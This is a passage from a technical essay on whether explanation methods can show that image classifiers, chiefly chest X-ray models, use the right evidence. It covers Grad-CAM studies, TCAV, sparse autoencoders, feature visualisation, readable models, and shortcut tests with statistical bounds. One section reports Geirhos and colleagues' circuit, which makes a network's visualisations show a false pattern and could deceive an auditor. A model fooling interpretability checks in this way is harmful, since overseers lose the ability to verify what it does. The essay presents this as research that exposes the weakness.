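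Knowing how Grad-CAM worked did not obviously make machine learning researchers unusually good at spotting errors. Five who used its maps on ImageNet were right 68.00 per cent of the time, while six who used similar training images were right 76.67 per cent. The groups are far too small to rank experts against the public.

### What surgeons like

Many studies of clinicians measure only opinions. In a survey cited in the review of medical imaging, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and ease of understanding, but the survey did not test their decisions. Surgeons were less enthusiastic in a survey by Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*.

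The 47 neurosurgeons saw one frame from a pituitary operation, on which a model had outlined the anatomy, and rated five additions to it. Average satisfaction was highest for maps of the model's certainty (4.18) and certainty scores (4.08), and lowest for the saliency map (3.62). When the surgeons ranked the options by preference, they placed the saliency map significantly below both certainty displays, but its rank did not differ significantly from that of any other addition or the plain outline.

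The displays were drawings with made-up values, so the survey measures what surgeons want from an explanation, not whether they could use one. Their preference for certainty is still sensible, because in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, a model's decision margin separated correct flags from incorrect ones better than its maps did.

### Reassurance about one patient

Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods are unlikely to help clinicians decide about individual patients. They accept that explanations can be useful for developing and auditing models. For clinical use, they recommend validating a model thoroughly, both at the hospital where it was developed and elsewhere, and they warn against requiring explanations before a model can be used.

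Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that explanations let physicians check a prediction against established knowledge and detect a model's reliance on artefacts or on the habits of one institution. They add that clinicians can't justify or contest a recommendation they don't understand. Jabbour and colleagues tested the first of these claims about as directly as a survey can, using maps meant to show that the model was relying on the wrong features, and found no clear benefit.

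The point about justification is harder to dismiss, because a doctor owes her patient an account of the diagnosis. But a map over the lung shows her only which area influenced the model, so she has to infer what evidence it used there. If she tells the patient that the model detected clouding when it relied on image texture produced by the imaging machine, she has unknowingly given him a false explanation.

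Validation measures average performance, and a doctor's patient may be one of the exceptions. This is a reason to use maps only if they can pick out the exceptions. The chest X-ray maps mostly could not, at least for findings that the models had flagged.

Training might help people read maps better. Suman Pal, a hospital physician who was not involved in the trial, called for research on teaching clinicians to recognise what such systems can and can't do. The husky and wolf experiment is some evidence that this could work, since people with no special background learned a model's rule from 15 images. But they studied many predictions from one model, including plenty of wrong ones, and their only task was to work out its rule. A clinician usually sees one map at a time, often long before anyone knows whether the diagnosis was right, and her attention is rightly on the patient. This difference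 supports the distinction that Ghassemi and colleagues draw between auditing a model and treating a patient.

The trial supports well the part of their warning that says a hospital can't count on maps to make clinicians catch a faulty model. The evidence is weaker for the other part, that maps make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The dog-breed study supports it, but the participants were members of the public and the errors were artificial. In the trial, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. But the biased model's maps in that trial highlighted irrelevant places, and false reassurance should be greatest when the map for a wrong diagnosis highlights the lungs. Pairing the same biased predictions with sensible-looking maps would test this.

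## Do concepts, feature visualisations or inspectable models do better?

An attribution map highlights part of an input, but the reader still has to guess which property of that part the network uses. Researchers have tried to remove this guesswork by testing for named properties, drawing the pattern that most strongly activates a unit, or replacing the network with a model whose rule people can read.

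### Asking about a named concept

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures whether a property the user names, such as stripes, influences a network's prediction of a class, such as zebra. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction at right angles to this classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations from the striped pictures.

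For each zebra picture x, TCAV computes how fast the zebra score *h* would rise if the layer's activations f(x) moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Suppose the layer has two units and *v* is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradients for four zebra pictures are (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5), (2, −1) and (−1, 1), the values of S are 0.8, 0.1, 1.0 and −0.2, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the sign of S, so the picture with 0.1 contributes as much as the one with 1.0.

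Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. If both sets are random, swapping them reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1, so the scores average 0.5 over many draws. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. At one layer, this test removed a misleading result in which dots had scored highly for zebras.

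A concept can pass the test even if it has very little influence. If the scores from 500 runs average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is about 0.002 and the result is highly significant. A developer should therefore look at the score as well as the test result.

The best evidence for TCAV comes from pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name written at the bottom. Kim and colleagues made four sets of these pictures, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words, and trained a network on each. A network could learn to use the caption, the object or both. To find out which, they tested the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the object had the higher TCAV scores. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less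 reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the object.

The researchers also showed 50 people SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients attribution maps from two of these networks. People correctly judged whether the object or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

TCAV also revealed a questionable reason in a medical model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Aneurysms that indicate a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the model often graded these mild cases as 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight.

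But TCAV tests only the concepts a user names, so it could reveal the planted tag and stripes only to someone who already suspected them. Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV gave fewer false alarms than attribution maps but missed the blurred background even when they tested for it by name. They found no significant difference between shortcut models and normal ones when they compared only the scores for clinical concepts. That doesn't prove the scores were the same, but an engineer who saw only those scores would have no reason to suspect a tag.

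A concept vector may also fail to represent the concept it is named after, because it captures whatever separates the user's pictures from the random ones. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. If a developer's examples of hospital tags all came from one scanner, the vector could partly represent that scanner's sharpness, and she might mistake the scanner's effect for the tag's.

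TCAV also has the saturation problem. S(x) is a gradient, so it can miss a tag that already contributes all it can to the pneumonia score.

### Finding concepts without names

A sparse autoencoder extracts candidate concepts from a network without the user having to list them. It relies on the hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction. For example, two units could represent a hospital token as (1, 0), clouding as (−0.5, 0.87) and a pacemaker as (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit has the same value for clouding and a pacemaker, so it can't distinguish them on its own, but the three directions are distinct.

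The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each set of activations x from a few directions dⱼ in amounts zⱼ:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second pushes most of the amounts to zero. A person or a language model then names a direction by examining the inputs for which its amount is large.

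*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to vision transformers and treats the features it finds as hypotheses to test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) studied models trained on unlabelled medical images and found features that match anatomy and that people can describe in words. These results suggest that autoencoders could flag a chest drain or a scanner's mark as a possible shortcut without anyone naming it first.

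Two 2026 papers use internal features to look for shortcuts. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how the concepts inside a vision transformer relate to one another. It flags concepts that the model relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in an unbiased setting. It reports examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. The search needs no human labels for the shortcuts, but it needs some knowledge of what an unbiased setting looks like. A developer lacks that knowledge if every available picture of a disease contains the same token.

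*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) audits features from chest X-rays in a collection where every training patient with a collapsed lung also has a chest drain, so a classifier could detect the treatment instead of the disease. An AI agent sees a row of X-rays with colour marking where one feature is most active, and judges whether the feature is a spurious cue. One version of the agent's instructions mentions the drains, and an agent given that version is checking a suspicion that a person already had, much as a TCAV user does. The agent also judges a feature by where it is active, so if a feature responds to image texture inside the lung, the agent could mistake it for a sign of disease.

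### Would a random autoencoder do as well?

Sparse autoencoders also need tests against known answers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs all explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The designs found almost exclusively the most common features. If the same holds for X-rays, an autoencoder could easily miss a token that appears on only a few of them.

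Real networks have no known list of features, so the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed or restricted one part at random values. The table gives results for one design on a language model. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

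| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder, which determines when features are active, fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their random baselines match the trained autoencoders. Among the baselines, one scores best on probing and another on editing. Across the three layers they studied, in two language models, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The baseline with the closest overall results is also less random than it sounds. Its directions can move as long as they keep a cosine similarity of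 at least 0.8 with their starting points, which lets a direction reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful feature at right angles to where it began. However, tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the probing score only to 0.64 and the editing score only to 0.68.

Random restrictions hardly affected how interpretable the features seemed. A language model described each feature from examples, and another predicted from the description which texts would activate it. These predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the trained autoencoder and 88 per cent for the one whose directions stayed near random. Being able to name a feature is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the network's own concepts.

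In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained ones. But features from random models tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, while features from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of them. The trained models had learned something more abstract, which the usual score did not detect.

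Both studies used language models. Korznikov and colleagues also compared features by eye in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Some of the trained features were clearer than random ones, but many were ambiguous. The exact numbers may not apply to X-rays, but people could make the same kind of mistake with them. White letters stand out on an X-ray, so even an untrained network might have a feature that people would call "hospital token".

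Even a real feature for the token would show only that the network's activations contain that information, which the classifier may not use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes inferring use from presence as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. To show that the feature affects the diagnosis, an experimenter must change its amount, zⱼ, and observe the output.

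### Drawing what a unit detects

Feature visualisation creates a picture meant to show what a unit in the network detects. The software starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation *a* with respect to the pixels, and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation:

new x = x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where η is the size of the step. Additional penalties discourage patterns that look like noise. For a unit that responds to feathers, the result may be an image full of feathers.

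These pictures can suggest good hypotheses. An early one for "dumbbell" showed an arm holding the dumbbell, as if the network had learned the two together. Kim and colleagues later tested this with TCAV, using 30 pictures of each concept, and found that arms influenced the dumbbell class more than the other concepts they tried did.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can also have nothing to do with how a unit treats photographs. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They then added a classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that visualisation produces. A circuit that combines them works like this, with *k* a very large number:

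B = max(0, D − k·E)
C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))
A = B + C.

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and the new unit A has the same activation as the feather unit. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A has the same activation as the doughnut unit. The optimisation therefore produces an image of a doughnut for a unit that, in photographs, responds only to feathers. Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every unit in the last layer of a network, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a variant of the circuit, they could make the visualisations show any pattern, including the Mona Lisa.

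A developer could use this trick to deceive an auditor, but most networks contain no such circuit, so the researchers also examined an unmodified network. If a visualisation for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. The researchers compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

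Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a drawing of a cat can have unusual colours and edges and still show a cat. But the middle layers are supposed to detect parts of objects, and a good visualisation should activate the same part detectors as a real image. The test covered only the last-layer units of one network, so other networks or methods may do better.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit for any method that shows the inputs with the highest and lowest activations. Suppose a user knows these two inputs and their activations, and wants to predict the activation for another image. If she always guesses halfway between the two activations, her error is at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two inputs guarantees a smaller error, and she can't be sure whether the activation will be closer to the highest value or the lowest.

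Two linear units are enough to show the problem. Let x₁ be the brightness of a hospital token and x₂ the amount of clouding, both between 0 and 1:

unit 1 = 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂
unit 2 = 0.1·x₁ + 0.9·x₂.

Each unit's activation is lowest, at 0, when the token and the clouding are both absent, and highest, at 1, when both are fully present. The two units' visualisations are therefore identical. But for a healthy patient whose X-ray has the token, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

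Like the theorem about attributions, this result concerns guarantees and doesn't show how often visualisations mislead in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. They also suggest building networks with a known structure, because the proof rules out guarantees unless the user already knows a lot about the function.

### Rudin's case for readable models

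*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) goes further and argues that important decisions should use models that need no separate explanation. An explanation that agreed with the network in every case could replace it. If the explanation sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about those cases, and a user doesn't know whether hers is one of them. Rudin also objects that maps don't show how a network uses what they highlight. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

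One of her alternatives is a rule list, a short series of if-then statements. An example in her paper predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used.

Another is a scoring system, which adds up a few whole numbers. An invented one for pneumonia might give two points for clouding and one each for fever and low oxygen, then convert the total into a probability:

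probability = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points)).

A patient with clouding and fever has three points and a probability of 73 per cent. If the training procedure had given a point to a hospital's token, the token would appear on the card, and any doctor could object to it before anyone used the model on a patient.

Rudin disputes the common belief that inspectable models must be less accurate. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and when the set of good models is large, it probably includes a simple one. This is plausible for tables of meaningful measurements, where she reports little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. Kim and colleagues point out that switching may be a burden for people who already have a complex model that works well. This practical objection doesn't answer Rudin's point that a wrong explanation can be dangerous.

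Images are harder, because a short rule about individual pixels can't recognise pneumonia. A person or a program first has to turn the pixels into measurements such as "clouding". If a neural network does this, a readable rule applied to those measurements doesn't show how the network recognised the clouding.

One response is the prototype network in *This Looks Like That* (2018), which Rudin co-wrote. The network compares patches of a new picture with patches from training pictures, then adds up the similarities to score each class. It can explain a bird's label by showing that the bird's head resembles that of a particular bird in the training set. But the network compares internal activations, so the similarity it measures may not match what a person sees. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that image compression and changes too small to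 notice could disrupt these comparisons. The network might therefore match two patches of lung because the same scanner produced them, while a radiologist sees clouding in both.

### What gets through a bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two stages. The first stage scores concepts that people have chosen, and the second predicts the class from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) developed this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from concepts such as bone spurs. A doctor who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and see how the grade changes, which she can't do with an attribution map.

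The scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, even when every concept looks correct. Suppose a pneumonia model has one concept, clouding, and its second stage diagnoses pneumonia when the clouding score is above 0.3.

| Clouding, token | Concept score | Reading at a cut-off of 0.5 | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.9 | clouding | pneumonia |
| yes, no | 0.6 | clouding | pneumonia |
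| no, yes | 0.4 | no clouding | pneumonia |
| no, no | 0.1 | no clouding | healthy |

A developer who checks the concept at the usual cut-off of 0.5 finds it right for all four patients. But the model diagnoses the third patient with pneumonia because the token raised his clouding score from 0.1 to 0.4. Training both stages together can cause this kind of leak if the token helps predict the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept scores can carry such extra information.

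Rounding each score to yes or no before the second stage closes this leak. The third patient's clouding becomes "no", so the second stage treats him exactly like the fourth. With five yes-or-no concepts, the second stage can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 kinds of patient, however large the first network is.

The first stage could still use one of those five answers as a signal for the token, for example by reporting a rare finding whenever the token is present. That would make the concept less accurate, so a developer could discover it by checking the answers against a radiologist's. It would be harder to discover that the first stage reports clouding because it detects the token. If clouding and the token always occur together in the available images, every concept label is correct and the rule "clouding means pneumonia" looks sound, although the model has never used the lung area of the image.

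The second stage still guarantees that two patients with the same concept scores always get the same diagnosis, so anyone can calculate the diagnosis for any set of scores. How the first stage arrives at those scores remains as uncertain as in any other network.

### When the choice of region is the answer

In another design, one network receives the whole X-ray and selects a patch, and a second network classifies the image from only that patch and its location. The patch seems better than an attribution map because the classifier received no other part of the image.

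But the selector can encode the answer in which patch it selects. Suppose it selects the left lung when the X-ray has a token and the right lung when it does not. The classifier can then learn to diagnose pneumonia whenever it receives a left lung, without using anything inside the patch. Every explanation highlights a lung, and blanking out the rest of the image after the selection never changes the diagnosis, even though the two networks together base the diagnosis on the token.

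*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes how training the selector and classifier together can lead to such codes. It proposes training the classifier separately on randomly chosen parts of the input. The position of a patch is then unrelated to the label, so training does not reward the classifier for learning that "left" means pneumonia. The selector can still influence the result by choosing among real evidence. If a healthy lung has one patch that looks cloudy and several that look clear, a selector that sees the token could pick the cloudy one.

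The diagnosis depends only on the selected patch and its position, so pixels outside the patch can affect it only by changing which patch the selector picks. A reader would probably take the highlighted region to mean that the rest of the image doesn't matter, which is a much stronger guarantee.

A developer can get the stronger guarantee by fixing the region the network sees instead of letting the network select it. If the software cuts the same rectangle from every X-ray, a token outside the rectangle can't affect the diagnosis, and the developer needs no experiment or explanation to show this. The rectangle has to be the same for everyone, because a crop that follows each patient's anatomy can reveal the anatomy's size, as the cut-out optic discs did. The network can still use any shortcut inside the rectangle, such as a pacemaker or the sharpness of a particular scanner's images.

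## What tests can support the claim?

Cropping images to a fixed region can't rule out shortcuts inside that region, so an evaluator has to test the classifier for them. She first states the claim and checks her explanation method on control models. She then uses the method's maps to look for suspicious cues and changes those cues one at a time. Finally, she tests the classifier on subgroups and at other hospitals, and reports exactly what her tests covered. The order matters because a mistake in an early step can make a later result meaningless.

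### Stating the claim

The claim that a model is right for the right reason is too vague to test unless it specifies the classifier, the patients, the cue and the largest effect the hospital would accept. For example, a testable claim is that adding the hospital's token to front-view X-rays of adults at three named hospitals changes the classifier's diagnosis from healthy to pneumonia for at most 1 per cent of patients.

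The training data can't show which cues to rule out. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) points out that two different sets of causes can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will keep predicting the label elsewhere. Radiologists and the staff who take the images therefore have to list the improper cues.

An evaluator should also set aside some X-rays for the final test, so that she can test a suspicious cue on different images from those in which she spotted it. Li (2026) took a similar precaution in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*. Li searched all 40,320 ways of matching eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background for the one on which 20 ImageNet classifiers did worst. With so many pairings to choose from, the worst one owes part of its difficulty on the photographs searched to chance, so Li measured its effect with other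 classifiers on 1,600 new photographs.

### Checking the explanation method

The evaluator next trains two kinds of control model on X-rays like the hospital's. The first kind is trained on data where the token appears only on X-rays of pneumonia patients, and the second on data where it appears equally often on X-rays with and without pneumonia. She confirms what each has learned by adding the token to new images and counting how many predictions change, as in the spurious score. The cat and dog experiment showed that a model trained without the cue is a poor substitute for the second kind.

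She then makes maps for both kinds of model. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected cue and explaining the class that the cue predicts. A map of an X-ray without the token, or a map for "healthy", could fail to show that the model uses the token as a sign of pneumonia.

If the maps highlight the token almost as often in the balanced models as in the shortcut models, the method can still suggest cues to test, but a highlighted token is very weak evidence that the hospital's classifier uses it. This comparison is not worth running for a method whose maps do not change in a randomisation test.

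A hospital that buys a finished classifier may be unable to retrain it. It then has to use a similar network for the control models, and the results may not fully apply to the classifier it bought.

### Swapping one cue

The evaluator makes maps of many X-rays with a method that has passed these checks, and notes every highlighted area that has no clinical meaning. She adds the cues on the staff's list, including those that maps show poorly, such as overall image sharpness. She then tests each cue with an intervention.

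A standard example comes from Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog and insect, cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. These are the results for a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on ImageNet:

| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% |
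| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |

Accuracy falls by 19.9 percentage points from the first row to the last, but 13.9 of those points are lost even when the new background suits the class, perhaps because of rough edges around the pasted object. Xiao and colleagues therefore attribute only the remaining 6.0 points to the wrong background. Across the networks they tested, this part of the drop was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes alone.

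Averages like these can hide much larger effects. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5 per cent of the objects had at least one background that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. In Li's test, average accuracy was 50.3 per cent with random combinations and 43.7 per cent with the hardest combination, and most of the drop came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. An evaluator should therefore report each cue's effect on each diagnosis separately.

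Swapping improper cues shows only what the classifier does not use. To show that it uses signs of disease, she can add or remove the disease while keeping the token the same. Oh and Jin's patient-positioning example needed this kind of edit, and image generators can now attempt it. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), readers who did not know which program had made each edit judged 224 of the new editor's 240 edits valid, compared with 197 of 240 for the earlier RadEdit.

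Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, report that counterfactual X-rays can reveal shortcuts in a medical classifier. *RoentMod* (2025) also used edited X-rays to correct a classifier. Adding them to its training data improved its performance on outside data for five of six conditions.

### When several shortcuts agree

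Swapping a cue can leave the diagnosis unchanged even when the classifier relies heavily on that cue. Suppose a classifier adds up points from four cues and diagnoses pneumonia if the total is above zero. Clouding is worth 1 point, and the token, the side letters and the image's sharpness are worth 2 each. If a cue points to "healthy", its points are subtracted instead.

If all four point to pneumonia, the total is 7. Swapping only the token, the letters or the sharpness lowers it to 3, which doesn't change the diagnosis. An evaluator who looks only at diagnoses would therefore conclude that the classifier uses none of the three shortcuts. But swapping any two of them together lowers the total to −1, and the classifier labels a patient with a clouded lung as healthy.

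Alavi found the same problem in networks that had learned eight planted shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs. Counting changed predictions revealed none of the shortcuts in three of five training runs, while measuring the change in the network's score revealed all eight. The evaluator should therefore record the score as well as the diagnosis, and swap some cues together.

### How edited images mislead

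Editing an input to test a cue can disturb the classifier and make a harmless cue look important. Researchers can check for this with a placebo, an edit of the same kind that leaves the cue's meaning unchanged. For a pasted token, this could be a blank label of the same size in the same corner. If the token changes 12 diagnoses out of 300 and the blank label changes 10, the test provides almost no evidence of an effect specific to the token.

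The placebo has to resemble the real edit closely. Alavi first compared each edit with simple changes to the pixels, and the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. When Alavi instead compared each edit with placebos of the same kind, the test wrongly confirmed none.

Li pasted every object back onto its own background and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than eight. Only 14 of the 20 classifiers held back for the test passed on the new photographs. This check can miss a disturbance, because a classifier that loses 50 correct answers and gains 50 others has the same total.

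When a generator alters the images, the equivalent placebo is to ask it to reproduce an image unchanged. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with 500 images, and the model's answers shifted much less than when the generator removed an object.

An edit can also fail to change the cue, which makes a harmful cue look harmless. When Alavi used a generator to replace backgrounds, only 14 to 43 per cent of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the background from land to water or the reverse. The evaluator's control models can help detect this failure. If she pastes the token onto X-rays in the same way and the model known to use the token doesn't respond, something is wrong with the pasting.

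Editing an image to test a classifier sometimes changes more than it should. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows chest X-rays in which generators were supposed to add only fluid in the lungs but also changed the patients' apparent age or race. If the classifier then gave a different diagnosis, we could not tell which change caused it.

Generators can also bring in associations from their own training data. Xiao and colleagues decided against using one to fill the space left by a removed object because it might, for example, put an insect on a flower. If most chest drains in a generator's training images appear beside collapsed lungs, the generator could alter the lung when it removes a drain.

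Software can catch some of these faults. The method in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) accepts an edit only if the target region changes enough and the rest of the image changes very little. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeats its test with a second generator of a different design to check that the result doesn't depend on the first. Radiologists still need to look at a sample of the edited images, because a small change in the right place can add or remove a sign of disease.

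Editing the image is also safer than editing the network's internal activations. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran networks on images with and without a cue, then replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without it. This removed most of the cue's effect in early layers but often failed to in late layers, because the effect no longer depended on that location alone. An evaluator who blanked out the activations at the cue's location in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the cue had no influence.

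### What 300 unchanged X-rays show

Suppose the evaluator pastes the token onto 300 X-rays that the classifier calls healthy, and every diagnosis stays the same. The true rate of change, *p*, may still be above zero. If it is, the chance of seeing no change in 300 independent cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

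She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the token changes at most about 1 per cent of such diagnoses. Among 10,000 similar patients, that could still mean about 100 false diagnoses. If no diagnoses change, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of X-rays, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 X-rays. If one of the 300 diagnoses had changed, the bound would be about 1.6 per cent.

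The calculation assumes that the 300 X-rays are a random sample, each from a different patient, and that the token could have changed the diagnosis in every test. If the classifier had already diagnosed pneumonia in 200 of the patients, a token that pushes towards pneumonia could not have changed those diagnoses. Only the other 100 tests would count, and the bound would be 3 per cent.

Failed edits weaken the result in the same way. The best success rate for Alavi's generated backgrounds was 43 per cent. If the edits had worked at that rate, they would leave 129 real tests and a bound of 2.3 per cent. The worst rate, 14 per cent, would leave 42 real tests and a bound of 6.9 per cent. Both bounds assume that the edits failed at random.

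Even when every edit works, the bound applies only to that token, that way of pasting it and that population of patients. A larger token or one in another corner could have a different effect. The bound also doesn't cover the side letters, the scanner's sharpness or any other cue she didn't test.

### Subgroups and other hospitals

Edited images never match real ones perfectly, so the evaluator also needs images from real patients who have the cue without the disease or the disease without the cue. She groups patients by diagnosis and cue, then reports the classifier's average accuracy and its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

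*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) made worst-group accuracy a well-known measure with Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent, but its accuracy was only 60.0 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

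Average accuracy can stay high because the difficult groups are small. Suppose a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time for 95 per cent of patients, and 60 per cent of the time for the 5 per cent in a difficult group. Its average accuracy is still 97 per cent.

Newer training methods do much better on Waterbirds. In Alavi's experiments, ordinary training reached 74.1 per cent accuracy in the worst group, and training on pictures with swapped backgrounds reached 94.0 per cent. The two papers trained their networks differently, so the rise from 60.0 to 74.1 per cent doesn't show that ordinary training has improved.

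Fixing one shortcut can make another more harmful. Alavi also trained networks on a version of the bird pictures in which a watermark was a second shortcut. Training on swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. In some of these pictures, a helpful background had previously outweighed the misleading watermark, but the retrained network no longer used the background. After any repair, the evaluator therefore has to repeat the tests for every cue, including the tests the classifier had already passed.

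Results for small subgroups also need error margins. If a classifier is right about all 20 patients in a subgroup, its true error rate there could still be as high as 14 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 300 X-rays.

Some classifiers refer uncertain cases to a person, which can make a subgroup's accuracy look better than it is. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied three models that answered about 80 per cent of the pictures in Waterbirds and declined the rest. When the models used the margin between their top two scores to decide which pictures to decline, the share answered in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. Swapping the background changed the margin, so a shortcut can affect which cases get an answer. An evaluator should report both the classifier's accuracy in each group and how often it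 answers there.

Testing at other hospitals can reveal cues that nobody listed, as it did with the COVID-19 networks. It is most informative at hospitals where the suspected cue doesn't predict the disease, for example because every patient's X-ray has a token. The hospitals must label the disease the same way, or a drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with shortcuts. The swap tests are still needed if accuracy holds steady at a new hospital, because some shortcuts work there too.

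### Reporting the result

A useful report states how many X-rays the evaluator used, how she chose and edited them, what results she got for the placebo and the control models, and which cues she did not test. For the token, the main finding could read: "In X-rays of 300 randomly chosen adults whom the classifier labelled healthy, pasting this token in the upper left corner changed no diagnosis (95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate of changed diagnoses: 1 per cent)."

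Alavi gives a formula that combines such results into a limit on the classifier's error when someone changes the tested cues. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, it is

error on ordinary images + c / (1 − d),

where *c* is the highest rate of changed predictions for any type of edit, and *d* is an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that altered the disease by mistake. With an ordinary error of 8 per cent, *c* of 2 per cent and *d* of 5 per cent, the limit is 10.1 per cent.

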